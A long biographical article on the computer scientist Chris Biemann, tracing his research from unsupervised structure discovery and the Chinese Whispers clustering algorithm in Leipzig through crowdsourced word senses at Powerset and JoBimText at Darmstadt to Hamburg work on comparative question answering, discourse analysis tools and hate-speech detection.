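# Chris Biemann: career and research from Leipzig to the language technology chair in Hamburg

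## Leipzig, 2002 to 2007: finding structure in text without labelled examples

Chris Biemann is a German computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to analyse and produce human language. Since October 2016 he has been Professor for Language Technology at Universität Hamburg, where he heads the Language Technology group. He earned his diploma and doctorate at the University of Leipzig. In his university profile, he sums up his doctoral research as the question of how much structure computers can detect in text on their own.

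### The price of rules and labels

In the early 2000s most language software either followed rules written by linguists or learned statistically from a corpus, a large collection of text. People had to label the corpus by hand, marking, for instance, which words were nouns and which names belonged to companies. Biemann's doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised and Knowledge-free Natural Language Processing in the Structure Discovery Paradigm* (2007), described problems with both approaches. Because rules interact, rule systems become slower to extend as they grow, and systems with several thousand rules still covered only a fraction of real sentences. Learning from labelled text produced more robust programs, but the labelling took a great deal of work, and a program trained on newspaper articles could do poorly on e-mail. English had annotated corpora and large lexical databases, but most other languages,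 including most of the major ones, lacked them.

Biemann wanted methods that were both unsupervised and knowledge-free, so that the same code would run on any language or specialist jargon for which someone could collect enough text. An unsupervised method learns from raw data, without examples that people have labelled, and a knowledge-free method uses no dictionaries, grammars or other hand-made language resources. A program that picks a meaning for an ambiguous word by comparing its sentence with dictionary definitions is unsupervised, because it needs no labelled sentences, but it is not knowledge-free, because it relies on the dictionary. Biemann's procedures still needed text that had already been split into words and sentences.

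Biemann's work drew on an older hypothesis from the American linguist Zellig Harris, that words with similar meanings turn up in similar contexts. Distributional semantics, the study of word meaning through context, rests on the same hypothesis. Biemann used it to develop a procedure he called structure discovery. A program looks for a regularity in raw text, such as a group of words that tend to appear next to the same words, and adds it to the text as a label. The next program uses the labelled text to look for something more abstract. Because no person supplies the labels, they are only numbers, and a reader has to look through the words in class 2 to see that they are past-tense verbs.

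Noam Chomsky had rejected procedures of this kind in the 1960s, arguing that a corpus is always finite and cannot replace a native speaker's intuitions. Biemann replied using Chomsky's own example. He predicted that his tagger, which sorted words into classes and counted which class tends to follow which, would give "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" a higher probability than the same words in reverse, even if neither string had ever occurred in its data. This was a prediction rather than a measurement, and a probability does not explain why a sentence is grammatical. Biemann conceded that linguistic theory tries to cover every type of construction, however rare, while his procedures aimed at the frequent ones.

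### Teachers and data

His earliest thesis in Universität Hamburg's *Publications* is his diploma thesis of September 2002, on extracting semantic relations from text using machine learning. A semantic relation is a link in meaning between two words, such as "dog" and "animal". He then wrote papers with Uwe Quasthoff on finding compound names automatically (2003), acquiring relations between words from repeated co-occurrence counts (2004), and building a dictionary from parallel texts, which are the same text in two languages (2005). He also worked with Gerhard Heyer on software that drew maps of related concepts for uses such as brainstorming sessions.

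Heyer supervised the doctorate, and Biemann credits him with distinguishing interesting questions from dead ends. Quasthoff's help included most of the text data for the thesis, which came from his projects, the Leipzig Corpora Collection and Deutscher Wortschatz. The amount of data mattered because the methods work better with more raw text. The largest German experiment used 40 million sentences. The German Research Foundation paid for three years of the work through a stipend in a Leipzig graduate school, and a programme at the University of Bergen paid for four months.

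The three have continued to write together. Heyer, Quasthoff and T. Wittig edited the first edition of the textbook *Wissensrohstoff Text* (roughly, "Text, the raw material of knowledge"), and Biemann contributed six chapters, two of them with Heyer. All three are authors of the 2022 edition, an introduction to text mining published by Springer Vieweg, with Biemann named first.

### Chinese Whispers

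To find groups of words, Biemann used the co-occurrence graph, a network whose nodes are words and whose weighted links show how strongly two words tend to appear together. A program counts how often two words share a sentence and tests whether they do so more often than expected by chance. If the test score passes a threshold, the program links the words and uses the score as the link's weight. Such a graph can contain hundreds of thousands of words. Most clustering algorithms available at the time, which divide a network into groups, were far too slow for a graph that large or required the user to choose the number of groups, or some other setting, in advance.

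Chinese Whispers, which Biemann first published with Sven Teresniak in 2005, avoids both problems. Vincenzo Moscati suggested the name, which comes from the children's game in which a message passes from ear to ear. Biemann's *Chinese Whispers* (2006), a workshop paper, gives the procedure in a few lines. Every node starts in its own class. The program then visits the nodes in random order. At each node, it adds up the weights of the links to neighbours in each class and gives the node the class with the largest total. It breaks ties at random. Each change takes effect before the program moves to the next node. The program makes further passes, each in a new random order, until nothing changes or it reaches a set number of passes.

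Take six words in two triangles: "guitar", "drums" and "bass", and "trout", "salmon" and "pike". Inside each triangle every link has weight 5. Because a bass is also a fish, one link of weight 1 joins "bass" to "trout". Number the starting classes 1 to 6 in the order just given, and suppose the first pass runs like this:

| Word visited | Totals for the neighbouring classes | New class |
|---|---|---|
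| drums | class 1 (guitar): 5; class 3 (bass): 5 | 1, by lot |
| bass | class 1 (guitar, drums): 10; class 4 (trout): 1 | 1 |
| guitar | class 1 (drums, bass): 10 | 1 |
| trout | class 5 (salmon): 5; class 6 (pike): 5; class 1 (bass): 1 | 5, by lot |
| pike | class 5 (trout, salmon): 10 | 5 |
| salmon | class 5 (trout, pike): 10 | 5 |

The instruments now share class 1 and the fish share class 5. A second pass changes nothing, because class 1 has a total of 10 at "bass" and class 5 has a total of 1, and at "trout" the totals are reversed. With another visiting order, the triangles might end up with different class numbers, or one might need an extra pass, but they could not merge. A class can cross between them only through the link between "bass" and "trout", which gives it a total of 1, while some class inside the other triangle always has at least 5. If that link also had a weight of 5,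 a class from the fish could have tied at "bass" in the first pass, won the random tie-break and spread over the whole graph.

The algorithm's main advantage is speed. Each pass takes time in proportion to the number of links, because the program looks only at a node's immediate neighbours. Biemann describes the algorithm as a simplified case of Markov chain clustering, a method by Stijn van Dongen that simulates random walks through the network. The running time of van Dongen's method grows with the square of the number of nodes. Van Dongen had considered keeping only the few strongest entries for each node, and Biemann reduced this to one. The algorithm needs few passes when the links have varied weights. On a graph of seven languages, with 22,805 words and 232,875 links, the result had settled after six passes. The user does not have to specify the number of groups, which suits language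 data because the number of topics in a collection or of meanings in a word is usually what the user wants to find out.

One drawback is that the algorithm's results vary between runs. Biemann tested it on two groups of four nodes, in which each node was linked to the rest of its own group and to one node in the other group, all with equal weight. The algorithm kept the groups apart in only half of the runs in the 2006 paper and in two thirds of 10,000 runs for his thesis, though the problem lessened as the groups grew. It is also not guaranteed to converge, since a node linked equally strongly to two classes can switch between them indefinitely. Each node gets exactly one class, so "bass" in the example above is classed only as an instrument, even though it can also mean a fish. A final step can soften this limit by giving a word shares in several classes according to its neighbours.

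A less obvious weakness appeared when Biemann applied standard Chinese Whispers to real text. He built a co-occurrence graph of 245,990 words from a German corpus of one million sentences, and the algorithm put 219,655 of the words, 89 per cent, into a single cluster. He could break up that cluster by deleting weak links and clustering the remainder again, three times, but he admitted there was no principled way to choose which clusters to split or how far. He called the algorithm "parameter-free", which is true of the procedure itself, but one still has to make choices when building the graph.

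### From languages to word classes

The algorithm was first used to sort a corpus of mixed languages. Most sentences are in one language, so words of the same language co-occur, and the large clusters of the graph are in effect word lists for the separate languages. In a test with 100,000 sentences from each of ten languages, Biemann reported that between 96.8 per cent (Dutch) and 99.99 per cent (Japanese) of a language's sentences were put in the right cluster. The algorithm could not separate Danish and Norwegian, which share almost half of their thousand most frequent words. Programs trained on labelled samples could already identify languages very well, but only the languages in their samples, and the most popular of them, TextCat, classified a row of x's as Nepali.

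Part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on, was the more ambitious test, because so much other language software used the tags. Biemann's tagger builds its own word classes in two ways. For each of the 10,000 most frequent words, it records which of the 200 most common words appear within two places to the left or right. It links words with similar records, and Chinese Whispers clusters the resulting graph. Rarer words appear too seldom for this method, so the tagger counts how many typical left and right neighbours two of them have in common. A further round of Chinese Whispers merges the two sets of classes wherever they contain the same words. The tagger uses the resulting lexicon, which has several hundred classes, to estimate how likely each class is to follow the two before it. It can then choose between classes when a word has more than one.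 For example, in "I saw the man with a saw", it put the first "saw" among the past-tense verbs and the second among the nouns. It classifies words outside the lexicon by their beginnings and endings.

Biemann clustered the rarer words of the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words, into 282 classes with an average purity of 88.8 per cent. Purity is the share of words in a class that have the class's most common tag in the corpus's own semi-automatic tagging. He compared this with 53 per cent in earlier work by Hinrich Schütze, though the tasks were related but not identical. Biemann's figure also excludes the 2,000 most frequent words, many of them grammatical words that had spread across his classes in earlier trials.

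He evaluated the complete tagger by perplexity, exp(*I* − *M*), where *I* is the entropy of the conventional tags and *M* is the information that the induced classes give about them. This is roughly the number of conventional tags still possible given the induced class, so 1 is perfect. The tagger scored 2.05 for English, 1.79 for German and 3.22 for Finnish, compared with 29, 19 and 20 when all words are in one class. A simple baseline that gives each of the 399 most common words its own class and groups the rest together already scores 3.1, 2.9 and 5.3. Other programs assigned the conventional tags for German and Finnish, and a semi-automatic process assigned those for English, so the scores wholly or partly measure agreement with software rather than with people.

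Biemann saw the limits of such scores and asked instead whether the tags were of any use. He trained a simple conventional tagger on hand-labelled German newspaper text, with and without the unsupervised classes as an extra clue. With 90 per cent of the text for training, accuracy rose from 93.4 to 95.3 per cent. With one per cent it rose from 71.3 to 85.7. This is the best evidence in the thesis for the value of raw text, because the gain is greatest where labels are scarce. Claudio Giuliano and Alfio Gliozzo then ran three other programs with no tags, with tags from a conventionally trained tagger and with Biemann's:

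| Task | Measure | No tags | Trained tagger | Unsupervised tagger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing word senses (English) | Senseval score | 0.717 | 0.733 | 0.735 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations (Dutch) | F1 | 0.778 | 0.786 | 0.782 |
| Marking phrases (English) | F1 | 0.882 | 0.930 | 0.904 |

F1 combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds. Biemann concluded that the two taggers were equally useful for most applications, and that hand-labelling for a new language was therefore unnecessary. The table only partly supports this. In the first two rows no difference is statistically significant, even between having tags and having none, so those tasks were poor tests of which tagger was better. In phrase marking, where tags clearly helped, the trained tagger did significantly better. Still, the unsupervised tags did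 help compared with having no tags, which is the comparison that matters for a language with no labelled text.

### Word senses

Word sense induction means finding the different meanings of a word from text alone, without a dictionary. The limit of one class per word is easy to avoid here, because the program clusters all of a word's neighbours in the co-occurrence graph after removing the word itself. Once "bass" is removed, few links connect its neighbours related to music with those related to fish, so the two groups tend to form separate clusters, each representing a sense. For "hip", a version that clusters the resulting clusters again found two broad uses, the body part and the music.

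To measure this without labelled senses, Biemann used a test by his Leipzig colleague Stefan Bordag. It merges the neighbourhoods of two unambiguous words, as if they were one word with two meanings, and checks whether the clustering can separate them. On 45 test words, the two methods performed about equally well. For nouns, Chinese Whispers had higher precision (90.0 per cent against 87.0), while Bordag's own algorithm, designed for the purpose, had higher recall (86.7 per cent against 79.5). With rare words, both found only about half the senses. Artificial ambiguity is probably easier to resolve than real ambiguity, since two words picked separately seldom have meanings as close as those of "school" the building and "school" the institution. Biemann thought the test was too small to show much about real disambiguation, and he presented this part of the thesis as a sketch.

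Biemann submitted the thesis on 7 July 2007, and the university accepted it on 19 November with the grade summa cum laude. *Das Structure Discovery Paradigma* (Biemann, 2008) summarised it in German for *Ausgezeichnete Informatikdissertationen 2007*, a volume of that year's outstanding dissertations in computer science. In 2011 Springer published *Structure Discovery in Natural Language*, a book on the same work, with a foreword by Antal van den Bosch of Tilburg, one of the thesis's three referees.

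Neural networks later became the main approach to both tagging and word sense induction. A language model, a program trained to predict words from their context, learns from raw text a numerical representation of each word in its sentence. Researchers can use these representations to train an accurate tagger with a modest amount of labelled data, or cluster them to find word senses. *Graph Clustering for NLP* (Ustalov, 2022), a set of tutorial slides, still presented Chinese Whispers alongside newer methods.

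## Powerset, Microsoft and TU Darmstadt, 2008 to 2016: from search engine to research group

After his doctorate, Biemann left university research for Powerset, a San Francisco company founded in 2005. Powerset wanted to build a web search engine that analysed sentences instead of only matching keywords. In May 2008 it released a search tool for Wikipedia that accepted whole questions, and in July Microsoft agreed to buy the company.

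### Searching by meaning

A keyword search engine keeps a list of the pages on which each word occurs and looks up the words of a query in that list. Microsoft's *Researching With Bing Reference* gives the example of "Who did Texaco acquire" and "who acquired Texaco". A keyword engine treats these questions almost alike because they contain nearly the same words, but the first is about what Texaco bought and the second is about who bought Texaco. Powerset's software analysed the grammar of questions and of Wikipedia's sentences, so it could distinguish the two. It could also match a question about when earthquakes "hit" San Francisco with a sentence in which they "strike".

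Satya Nadella, then a senior vice president at Microsoft, wrote in the purchase announcement, *Powerset joins Live Search*, that roughly a third of searches did not get an answer on the first search and first click. He attributed this partly to differences in wording. For instance, search engines did not connect "shrub" with "tree" and could not distinguish "cancer" the disease from the star sign. Powerset had hoped to analyse every sentence on the web, but Microsoft used its technology more narrowly in Bing, launched in June 2009, to run an enhanced version of Wikipedia in the reference section.

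Biemann writes in his career summary that he worked at Powerset for two years in software development, but he gives no dates. A paper of his from July 2010 still gives Powerset as his address, and he took up his post in Darmstadt in 2011, so the two years probably ran from 2008 to 2010. An undated staff list from ParGram, a project that develops grammars for computers, includes him in a group of six led by Valerie Nygaard that worked on statistical text processing and classification. The list does not give individual duties, but his talks and papers show that he worked on word senses.

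In his talk *Word Sense Induction and Disambiguation at Powerset*, Biemann explained why a search company needed this work. People who type several keywords usually make the meaning clear, since "flying jets" and "ny jets" hardly overlap. Ambiguity becomes a problem when the engine adds synonyms to its index so that people can find pages using words the pages don't contain. In *Crowdsourcing Linguistic Datasets* (2016), a summer-school lecture, he gave the example of the query "carry case". WordNet, a large hand-made database of English words, lists "expect" as a synonym of "carry", in the sense of being pregnant, and a case can be a lawsuit. An engine that added every synonym could therefore return a page about someone expecting a lawsuit.

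### Paying people for synonyms

WordNet's senses were too numerous to be much help, and programs that tried to choose between them were at most 80 per cent accurate. Biemann's Leipzig method could find senses in raw text, but the resulting clusters were hard to connect with existing dictionaries, as applications often required. He and Nygaard therefore gave up the knowledge-free ideal of his thesis and used Microsoft's money to pay people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for small sums.

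Biemann's *Turk Bootstrap Word Sense Inventory 2.0* (2012) describes the three tasks in the procedure. Workers first read a Wikipedia sentence with one noun marked and suggested words that could replace it. A program grouped the sentences whose substitutes overlapped, so that each group stood for one sense. Other workers checked the groups, and one sentence from each became the example for its sense. In the third task, workers matched new sentences with these examples. If they could match a large number without finding a new sense, work on that noun ended. Otherwise the unmatched sentences went back to the first task. Nouns needed 1.56 rounds on average.

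Two uses of a noun belong to the same sense if much the same words can replace them. By this test, "magazine" had two senses. For one, the workers most often suggested "publication" (42 times), "periodical" (32) and "journal" (30), and for the other "cartridge" (6), "clip" (5) and "chamber" (3). The nouns had an average of 2.4 senses each, compared with 6.3 in WordNet, though "stock" had eleven, including shares and broth.

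The 2012 version covers 1,012 frequent nouns and includes 145,209 sentences in which workers largely agreed on the noun's sense. It cost about $8.30 per noun. Biemann used small, low-paid tasks to find reliable workers, built up a pool of about 50 and paid them bonuses for doing a lot of work. When he checked 100 nouns by hand, the most common fault was a missing minor sense. There were eight such cases, and none of the missing senses accounted for more than 4 per cent of the sampled sentences. In two cases the workers could not agree on a distinction, such as whether "century" means the same in "over the centuries" and "the 16th century".

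He then trained a program to choose the sense of each ambiguous noun and supply its substitutes. *Co-occurrence Cluster Features for Lexical Substitutions in Context* (July 2010) describes the clues the program used. Most were nearby words and their parts of speech. For the rest, Biemann returned to Chinese Whispers and clustered the words that co-occur with each noun in 60 million Wikipedia sentences. The cluster that shared the most words with the sentence served as a clue. In Leipzig he had found no principled way to decide how fine the clusters should be. This time he made 45 versions and used the labelled sentences to pick the most useful ones.

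On 204 ambiguous nouns from an earlier release, the program chose the right sense in 83.0 per cent of cases. It reached 80.7 per cent without the clusters, and always choosing the commonest sense would have given 71.5. Biemann also took 500 sentences and asked workers whether the three leading substitutes for the chosen sense preserved the meaning. Three workers judged each item, and an item without a majority for yes or no counted as "somewhat":

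| Substitutes chosen by | Yes | Somewhat | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' sense labels | 93.8% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Trained program | 91.2% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| Chance | 2.4% | 0.6% | 97.0% |

The program came close to the human labels, but the test was easier than the sense test. The 500 sentences came from all 397 nouns in the release, and almost half of those nouns had only one sense, so the program had no choice to make for them. When it offered substitutes only in the 70 per cent of cases where its confidence was highest, the share of bad substitutes fell to 0.9 per cent. Biemann left a trial in a real search application for later, so this test did not establish whether the substitutes improved search. The method worked only for nouns on the list, and adding a noun meant paying workers again.

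### Text in two dimensions

From 2011 to 2016 Biemann headed the Language Technology group in the computer science department of TU Darmstadt. His career summary does not specify whether he was a junior or a full professor there. In Darmstadt he returned to raw text and looked for a way to generate substitutes for any word without paying for them.

He developed the method with Martin Riedl, a member of the group, and they described it in *Text: Now in 2D!* (2013). The title refers to the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between a word's relations to the words around it in a sentence and its relations to absent words that a reader associates with it. Biemann and Riedl treated the sentence as one dimension of a text and added a second, a column of similar words for each word.

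The program first splits every observation into a word and its context. In "I gave a book to the girl", a parser, which analyses grammar, identifies "book" as the object of "gave". The program stores "book" with the context "gave @", where @ marks the word's position. A simpler version uses the words immediately before and after as the context. The later steps are the same for both kinds of context.

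For each word *w*, the program keeps a set *C*(*w*) of its most characteristic contexts, usually up to 1,000. To rank them, it can multiply how often the word and context occur together by the logarithm of how far that exceeds chance. Without the multiplication, very rare contexts would crowd out more useful ones. The similarity of two words is then simply the number of contexts they share:

sim(*a*, *b*) = |*C*(*a*) ∩ *C*(*b*)|

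The program scales well because it compares only words that share at least one context. A cluster of eight servers processed 120 million sentences in less than a day, not counting parsing.

The resulting lists mix the senses of an ambiguous word. The words most similar to "cold" included "heat", "weather", "temperature", "rain", "flu" and "disease". To choose among them, the program uses the sentence at hand. "I caught a nasty cold" provides two contexts, "caught @" and "nasty @", and the program looks up how strongly each candidate is tied to each of them in the corpus. "Weather" scores 139.4 with "nasty", but 0 with "caught", because the stored data contain no case of anyone catching weather. The program adds 1 to each score and takes the harmonic mean:

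2 / (1/140.4 + 1/1) ≈ 1.99

An ordinary average of the same two numbers would be 70.7. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so with two contexts, a candidate missing from one always scores below 2, however well it fits the other. "Disease", "flu" and "heat" had occurred in both contexts and took the top three places. "Heat" is obviously wrong, but it ranked that high because the program uses only data on which words occur together. With 200 candidates instead of ten, the list began with "virus", "disease", "infection" and "flu", and "heat" dropped to seventh.

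Biemann and Riedl tested the lists by measuring how close each word was in WordNet to the words listed as similar to it. A score of 1 means that two words share a sense, and distant words score near 0. More text greatly improved the results for rarer words. With one million sentences, the ten words nearest to "tint" included "button", "meat" and "beer" and averaged 0.08. With 120 million, the list began with "hue", "shade" and "color" and averaged 0.41. On very large corpora, simply counting shared contexts scored better than the more elaborate measures they compared it with. In a separate test against substitutes suggested by people, taking into account the sentence a word appeared in improved the ranking for every part of speech. WordNet is an imperfect standard because it lacks some senses. It listed "anime" only as a kind of resin, so "manga" and "cartoon" counted as poor matches.

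Biemann and Riedl called their approach unsupervised and knowledge-free. That fits the similarity calculation, but both versions in the WordNet test relied on part-of-speech tags from the Stanford parser, which was trained on hand-annotated sentences. Full grammatical analysis helped greatly with small corpora but only slightly with large ones. For a language with plenty of text but no parser, neighbouring words might therefore be enough.

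The group released the software as JoBimText under a free licence. Biemann has described it as a joint development with IBM Research, and cites a 2013 paper by Alfio Gliozzo and colleagues on displaying its word graphs. Gliozzo had earlier helped to test the Leipzig tagger. *JOBIMVIZ* (Ruppert, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2015) presented a web version for browsing similar words and clusters of senses. Riedl and Biemann also used JoBimText to recognise multi-word terms and split compound words.

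### Tools for labelling text

Methods that learn from raw text still need labelled text for testing. At Darmstadt, Biemann worked with Seid Muhie Yimam, Iryna Gurevych and Richard Eckart de Castilho to build tools for producing it. Their best-known tool, WebAnno, lets several people label the same text in a web browser, with separate layers for information such as parts of speech and names. The four wrote a chapter on such tools with Kalina Bontcheva for the *Handbook of Linguistic Annotation* (2017).

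Biemann also helped to organise shared tasks, in which teams train programs on the same labelled data and the organisers score the programs on text the teams have not seen. The University of Hamburg's *Scientific Activities* lists the October 2014 GermEval task in Hildesheim, in which teams had to find named entities, such as people, places and organisations, in German text. A GermEval task on German lexical substitution followed in 2015.

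### Vectors or graphs

In December 2016, two months after moving to Hamburg, Biemann gave an invited talk in Osaka that drew on the Darmstadt work. By then, most researchers represented each word as a dense vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, almost none of them zero. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The program word2vec, released in 2013, had made such vectors quick to compute from large corpora. In *Vectors or Graphs?* (2016), Biemann argued that dense vectors dominated more for technical convenience than for linguistic reasons, since much standard software could not handle sparse data, in which most values are zero, without storing all the zeros.

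JoBimText stores only the contexts in which a word has occurred, and people can read them. To explain why "anaconda" and "python" are similar, the program can list contexts they share, showing that both coil up, swallow and digest. The individual numbers in a dense vector rarely mean anything to a reader, and training on a slightly different corpus produces entirely different ones. Biemann also objected to fixing the vector's length in advance. Language has a few very common patterns and a long tail of rare ones, so he thought no length could be correct, and a short vector would blur the finer distinctions. He pointed out that the best length in published experiments varied with the task and the data.

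His strongest practical example was "bank". If a corpus mentions money far more often than rivers, the vector for "bank" sits among financial terms, including the names of many individual banks. More text adds more of these names, so a program that clusters the neighbours to find senses may never find the river sense. His example of "anaconda" and "python" is less convincing. "Python" is the word most similar to "anaconda", while "anaconda" ranks only 26th for "python", which he took as a sign that the graph does not convert easily into a space with distances. But rankings by distance can be just as one-sided, since the nearest city to a village may have dozens of places closer to it than that village.

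Biemann also described the advantages of vectors over graphs. Vectors can score the similarity of any two words, even unrelated pairs such as "rooster" and "voyage", which a graph may not link. They suit analogies, and a program can combine the vectors of single words to represent a phrase it has never seen. He therefore proposed using both graphs and vectors. A program could find a word's senses in the graph and use vectors to recognise them in new sentences, or find an analogy with vectors and explain it with the graph.

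Some researchers kept working on graphs. Mao and Willits, in *Graphical vs. Spatial Models of Distributional Semantics*, built one from distributional data because spatial models had trouble with indirect relations between words. Most of the field chose vectors instead. A language model's vector for a word depends on the sentence, so "bank" can have different vectors for a riverbank and a lender, which addresses part of Biemann's criticism. The vectors are still hard to read, and researchers need separate methods to work out what the numbers represent. Biemann has adopted vectors too. In 2024, he and Hans Ole Hatzel published *Story Embeddings*, on representing whole stories as vectors.

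## Research in Hamburg since 2016: word meaning, arguments, online hate and language models

After moving to Hamburg, Biemann kept working on graphs of words for several years, and the Language Technology group took up large language models as they improved. Most of the group's papers have several authors, with Biemann's name last or near the end. In computer science the last author is often the project's senior researcher, though the order of names does not show who did which part of the work.

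### Splitting words into senses

Chinese Whispers puts each word in exactly one class, so "bank" can be grouped with rivers or with finance but not with both. *Watset* (Ustalov, Panchenko and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by splitting ambiguous words into senses before clustering the whole graph. Biemann had already sketched this idea in the book version of his thesis. He was the third of the paper's four authors. Alexander Panchenko did most of his work on it in Hamburg, while Dmitry Ustalov and Simone Paolo Ponzetto were in Mannheim.

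As in Biemann's Leipzig work on word senses, the program first clusters each word's neighbours, using Chinese Whispers or another ordinary algorithm. In the article's example, "bank" has four senses. The first sense's neighbours include "riverbank" and "streambank", and the second's are "building" and "bank building".

But "building" is ambiguous too, so the program compares the neighbours of each of its senses with those of the second sense of "bank". With "bank" and "building" themselves counted, the second sense of "bank" has the set {bank, bank building, building}. One sense of "building" has the set {bank, bank building, construction}. These share two of their three words, which gives a cosine similarity of 2/√(3 × 3) = 2/3. The other sense of "building" has only "edifice" and scores 0, so the program links "bank" to the first.

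Once the program has done this for every word, it has a new graph in which each node is a sense. It clusters that graph and then drops the sense numbers, so "bank" can appear in several of the final clusters. A simplified version, which ran faster and did about as well, skips the comparison. "Building" falls into exactly one cluster of the neighbours of "bank", and "bank" into exactly one cluster of the neighbours of "building", so the program can link those two senses directly.

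The article reports competitive results on three tasks: grouping synonyms, grouping words into classes such as fruits, and finding sets of verbs with their typical subjects and objects. The links in the synonym graph came from hand-made dictionaries, so the graph was not knowledge-free. The method weighted these links with word vectors, combining graphs and vectors as Biemann had proposed in 2016.

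### Which is better?

Search engines of the late 2010s could answer many factual questions directly, but they treated comparative questions such as "Is Python faster than Matlab?" like any other query. *Answering Comparative Questions* (Schildwächter, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2019) presented the Comparative Argumentative Machine (CAM), which gathers sentences from the web that compare two things. Biemann was the fifth of six authors.

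The user enters two objects and, optionally, aspects such as speed, each with a weight from 1 to 5. CAM searches 14.3 billion English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A classifier then uses the words between the two names to decide whether a sentence compares the objects and, if so, whether the first is better or worse. It was good at recognising sentences without a comparison (F1 of 0.92) but poor at recognising "worse" (0.46). The main problem was negation, so the team added a rule that reverses common negated phrases.

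Each sentence gets a score *s* based on its search score *e* and the highest search score for that query, *e*<sub>max</sub>. If the sentence mentions the chosen aspect, it gets a bonus α, which is the aspect's weight times *e*<sub>max</sub>. Then

*s* = α + *e* + *e*<sub>max</sub> if the classifier is at least 80 per cent confident, and *s* = (α + *e*) / 10 if it is not.

If *e*<sub>max</sub> is 10, a sentence with a search score of 6 that mentions an aspect of weight 1 scores 26 when the classifier is confident and 1.6 when it is not. CAM adds up the scores for each side and counts "Matlab is worse than Python" in favour of Python.

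Fourteen people answered 34 comparative questions, using CAM for half of them and a keyword search of the same sentences for the rest. With CAM they were right 95 per cent of the time, against 81 per cent with keywords, and were about 20 per cent faster. Nine others, who could explore the systems freely, were also more accurate with CAM (84 against 75 per cent) but not clearly faster. The team chose only questions for which the collection held at least 20 supporting sentences, so the study shows that CAM presented evidence well when there was plenty of it, but gives little evidence about questions that few people discuss online.

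CAM 2.0 followed in 2024, with Biemann seventh of eight authors. Users can type a whole question instead of filling in a form, and the system writes a summary. It detected comparative sentences with an F-score of 0.85, but many such sentences don't help someone make a choice, for example "I swear Audi drivers are much worse than BMW ones".

Nikishina, Anwar and colleagues (2025), in *How to Compare Things Properly?*, therefore had people grade 1,729 sentences from CAM 2.0 for relevance. Biemann was last of seven authors. The scale runs from 0 to 3:

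| Grade | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cats are smarter than dogs | Names both and gives a ground for the choice |
| 2 | Cats are better than dogs | Names both but gives no ground |
| 1 | Cats do not require a lot of time | Useful, but only about one of them |
| 0 | I used to have a cat | Irrelevant |

Five trained linguists agreed closely on a sample, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. GPT-4 reached 0.68 against the linguists' majority grades but 0.43 against the grades of the 282 online workers who labelled the full set. It gave a 1, where people had given a 3, to a sentence listing several advantages of ceramic knives over steel ones.

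The team then had ChatGPT write comparisons of about 300 words from numbered sentences, citing the number of each sentence it used. This lets readers trace an argument to its source, which they can't do with an ordinary chatbot answer. The instructions asked for about 15 arguments, but on average only nine or ten of the retrieved sentences were relevant. ChatGPT had to make up the rest and mark them as generated, so a third or more of the arguments in a typical answer would have no source.

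The quality of such answers is also hard to judge. *Argument-Based Comparative Question Answering Evaluation Benchmark* (Nikishina, Anwar and colleagues, 2025, with Biemann last of nine authors) sets out 15 criteria and reports how people and six language models applied them. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, was the best judge, and GPT-4 gave the best answers.

### Tools for the humanities

Researchers who study interviews or public debates often mark passages with their own categories, a method called qualitative data analysis. The group's open-source Discourse Analysis Tool Suite supports this work. *Extending the Discourse Analysis Tool Suite with Whiteboards for Visual Qualitative Analysis* (Fischer, Schneider et al., 2024) added whiteboards to it. Biemann was the last of seven authors, listed after Gertraud Koch.

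A new project usually starts with new categories, so there are no labelled examples to train a program on. *Semi-automatic Sequential Sentence Classification in the Discourse Analysis Tool Suite* (Fischer and Biemann, 2025) presents an assistant that changes its method as the researcher works. At first it gives a language model instructions but no examples (zero-shot prompting). Once the researcher has labelled some sentences, it adds a few of them to the instructions (few-shot prompting). When there are enough labels, it switches to a model fine-tuned, or trained further, on them. In Leipzig, Biemann had found that raw text helped most where labels were scarce. The assistant similarly relies at first on what the language model has learned from raw text, then increasingly on the researcher's labels.

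Tim Fischer and Biemann tested three open models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, and a smaller sentence tagger on five sets of labelled text. The suggestions improved with more examples. In a 2024 study covering a wider range of tasks, they had found the same three models more promising for English projects than for German ones. Tests on text that is already labelled cannot show whether the suggestions save researchers time or bias them towards the model's interpretation.

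### Hate speech and insults

With Seid Muhie Yimam, a colleague from his Darmstadt years, and Abinew Ali Ayele, Biemann has studied hate speech in Amharic, one of the main languages of Ethiopia. For a 2024 paper on which Biemann was the last of five authors, the team collected 8,258 tweets. Annotators marked whether each tweet was hateful or offensive, whom it targeted and how strong the hate or offense was. Most tweets were rated at the milder end, and ethnic and political targets often overlapped.

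The best model, Afro-XLMR-large, reached an F1 of 75.3 per cent for the category and 70.6 for the target. Its F1 for strength was only 29.4, but its strength ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with the human ones. It apparently often missed the exact rating but put the tweets in roughly the right order, which may be enough for a moderator deciding what to read first.

A second 2024 paper, with Biemann as the last of four authors, was about 2,000 Amharic memes from Facebook, Twitter and Telegram. A program that used only the words was right 63 per cent of the time, one that used only the picture 69 per cent, and one that used both 75 per cent. The annotators agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect), so some of the program's errors may be on memes that people would also disagree about.

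A platform that detects a toxic message can delete it or leave it up. In *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a third option, rewriting the message. If a customer calls a late delivery service "trash", the rewrite should remove the insult but keep the anger, because the complaint is real. Xintong Wang of the Hamburg group was the first of six authors, and Biemann was the last.

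Their dataset, ToxiRewriteCN, has 1,556 triplets, each containing an offensive Chinese sentence or dialogue, a rewrite with the same emotion, and the offensive words. The team first removed hate speech and attacks on groups, which they thought no rewrite could make acceptable. Alibaba's model Qwen-Max then drafted rewrites for 5,132 candidates. Three annotators accepted 482 drafts unchanged and corrected 1,085. They rejected the rest of the candidates as too toxic or not toxic, and a final check removed 11 more.

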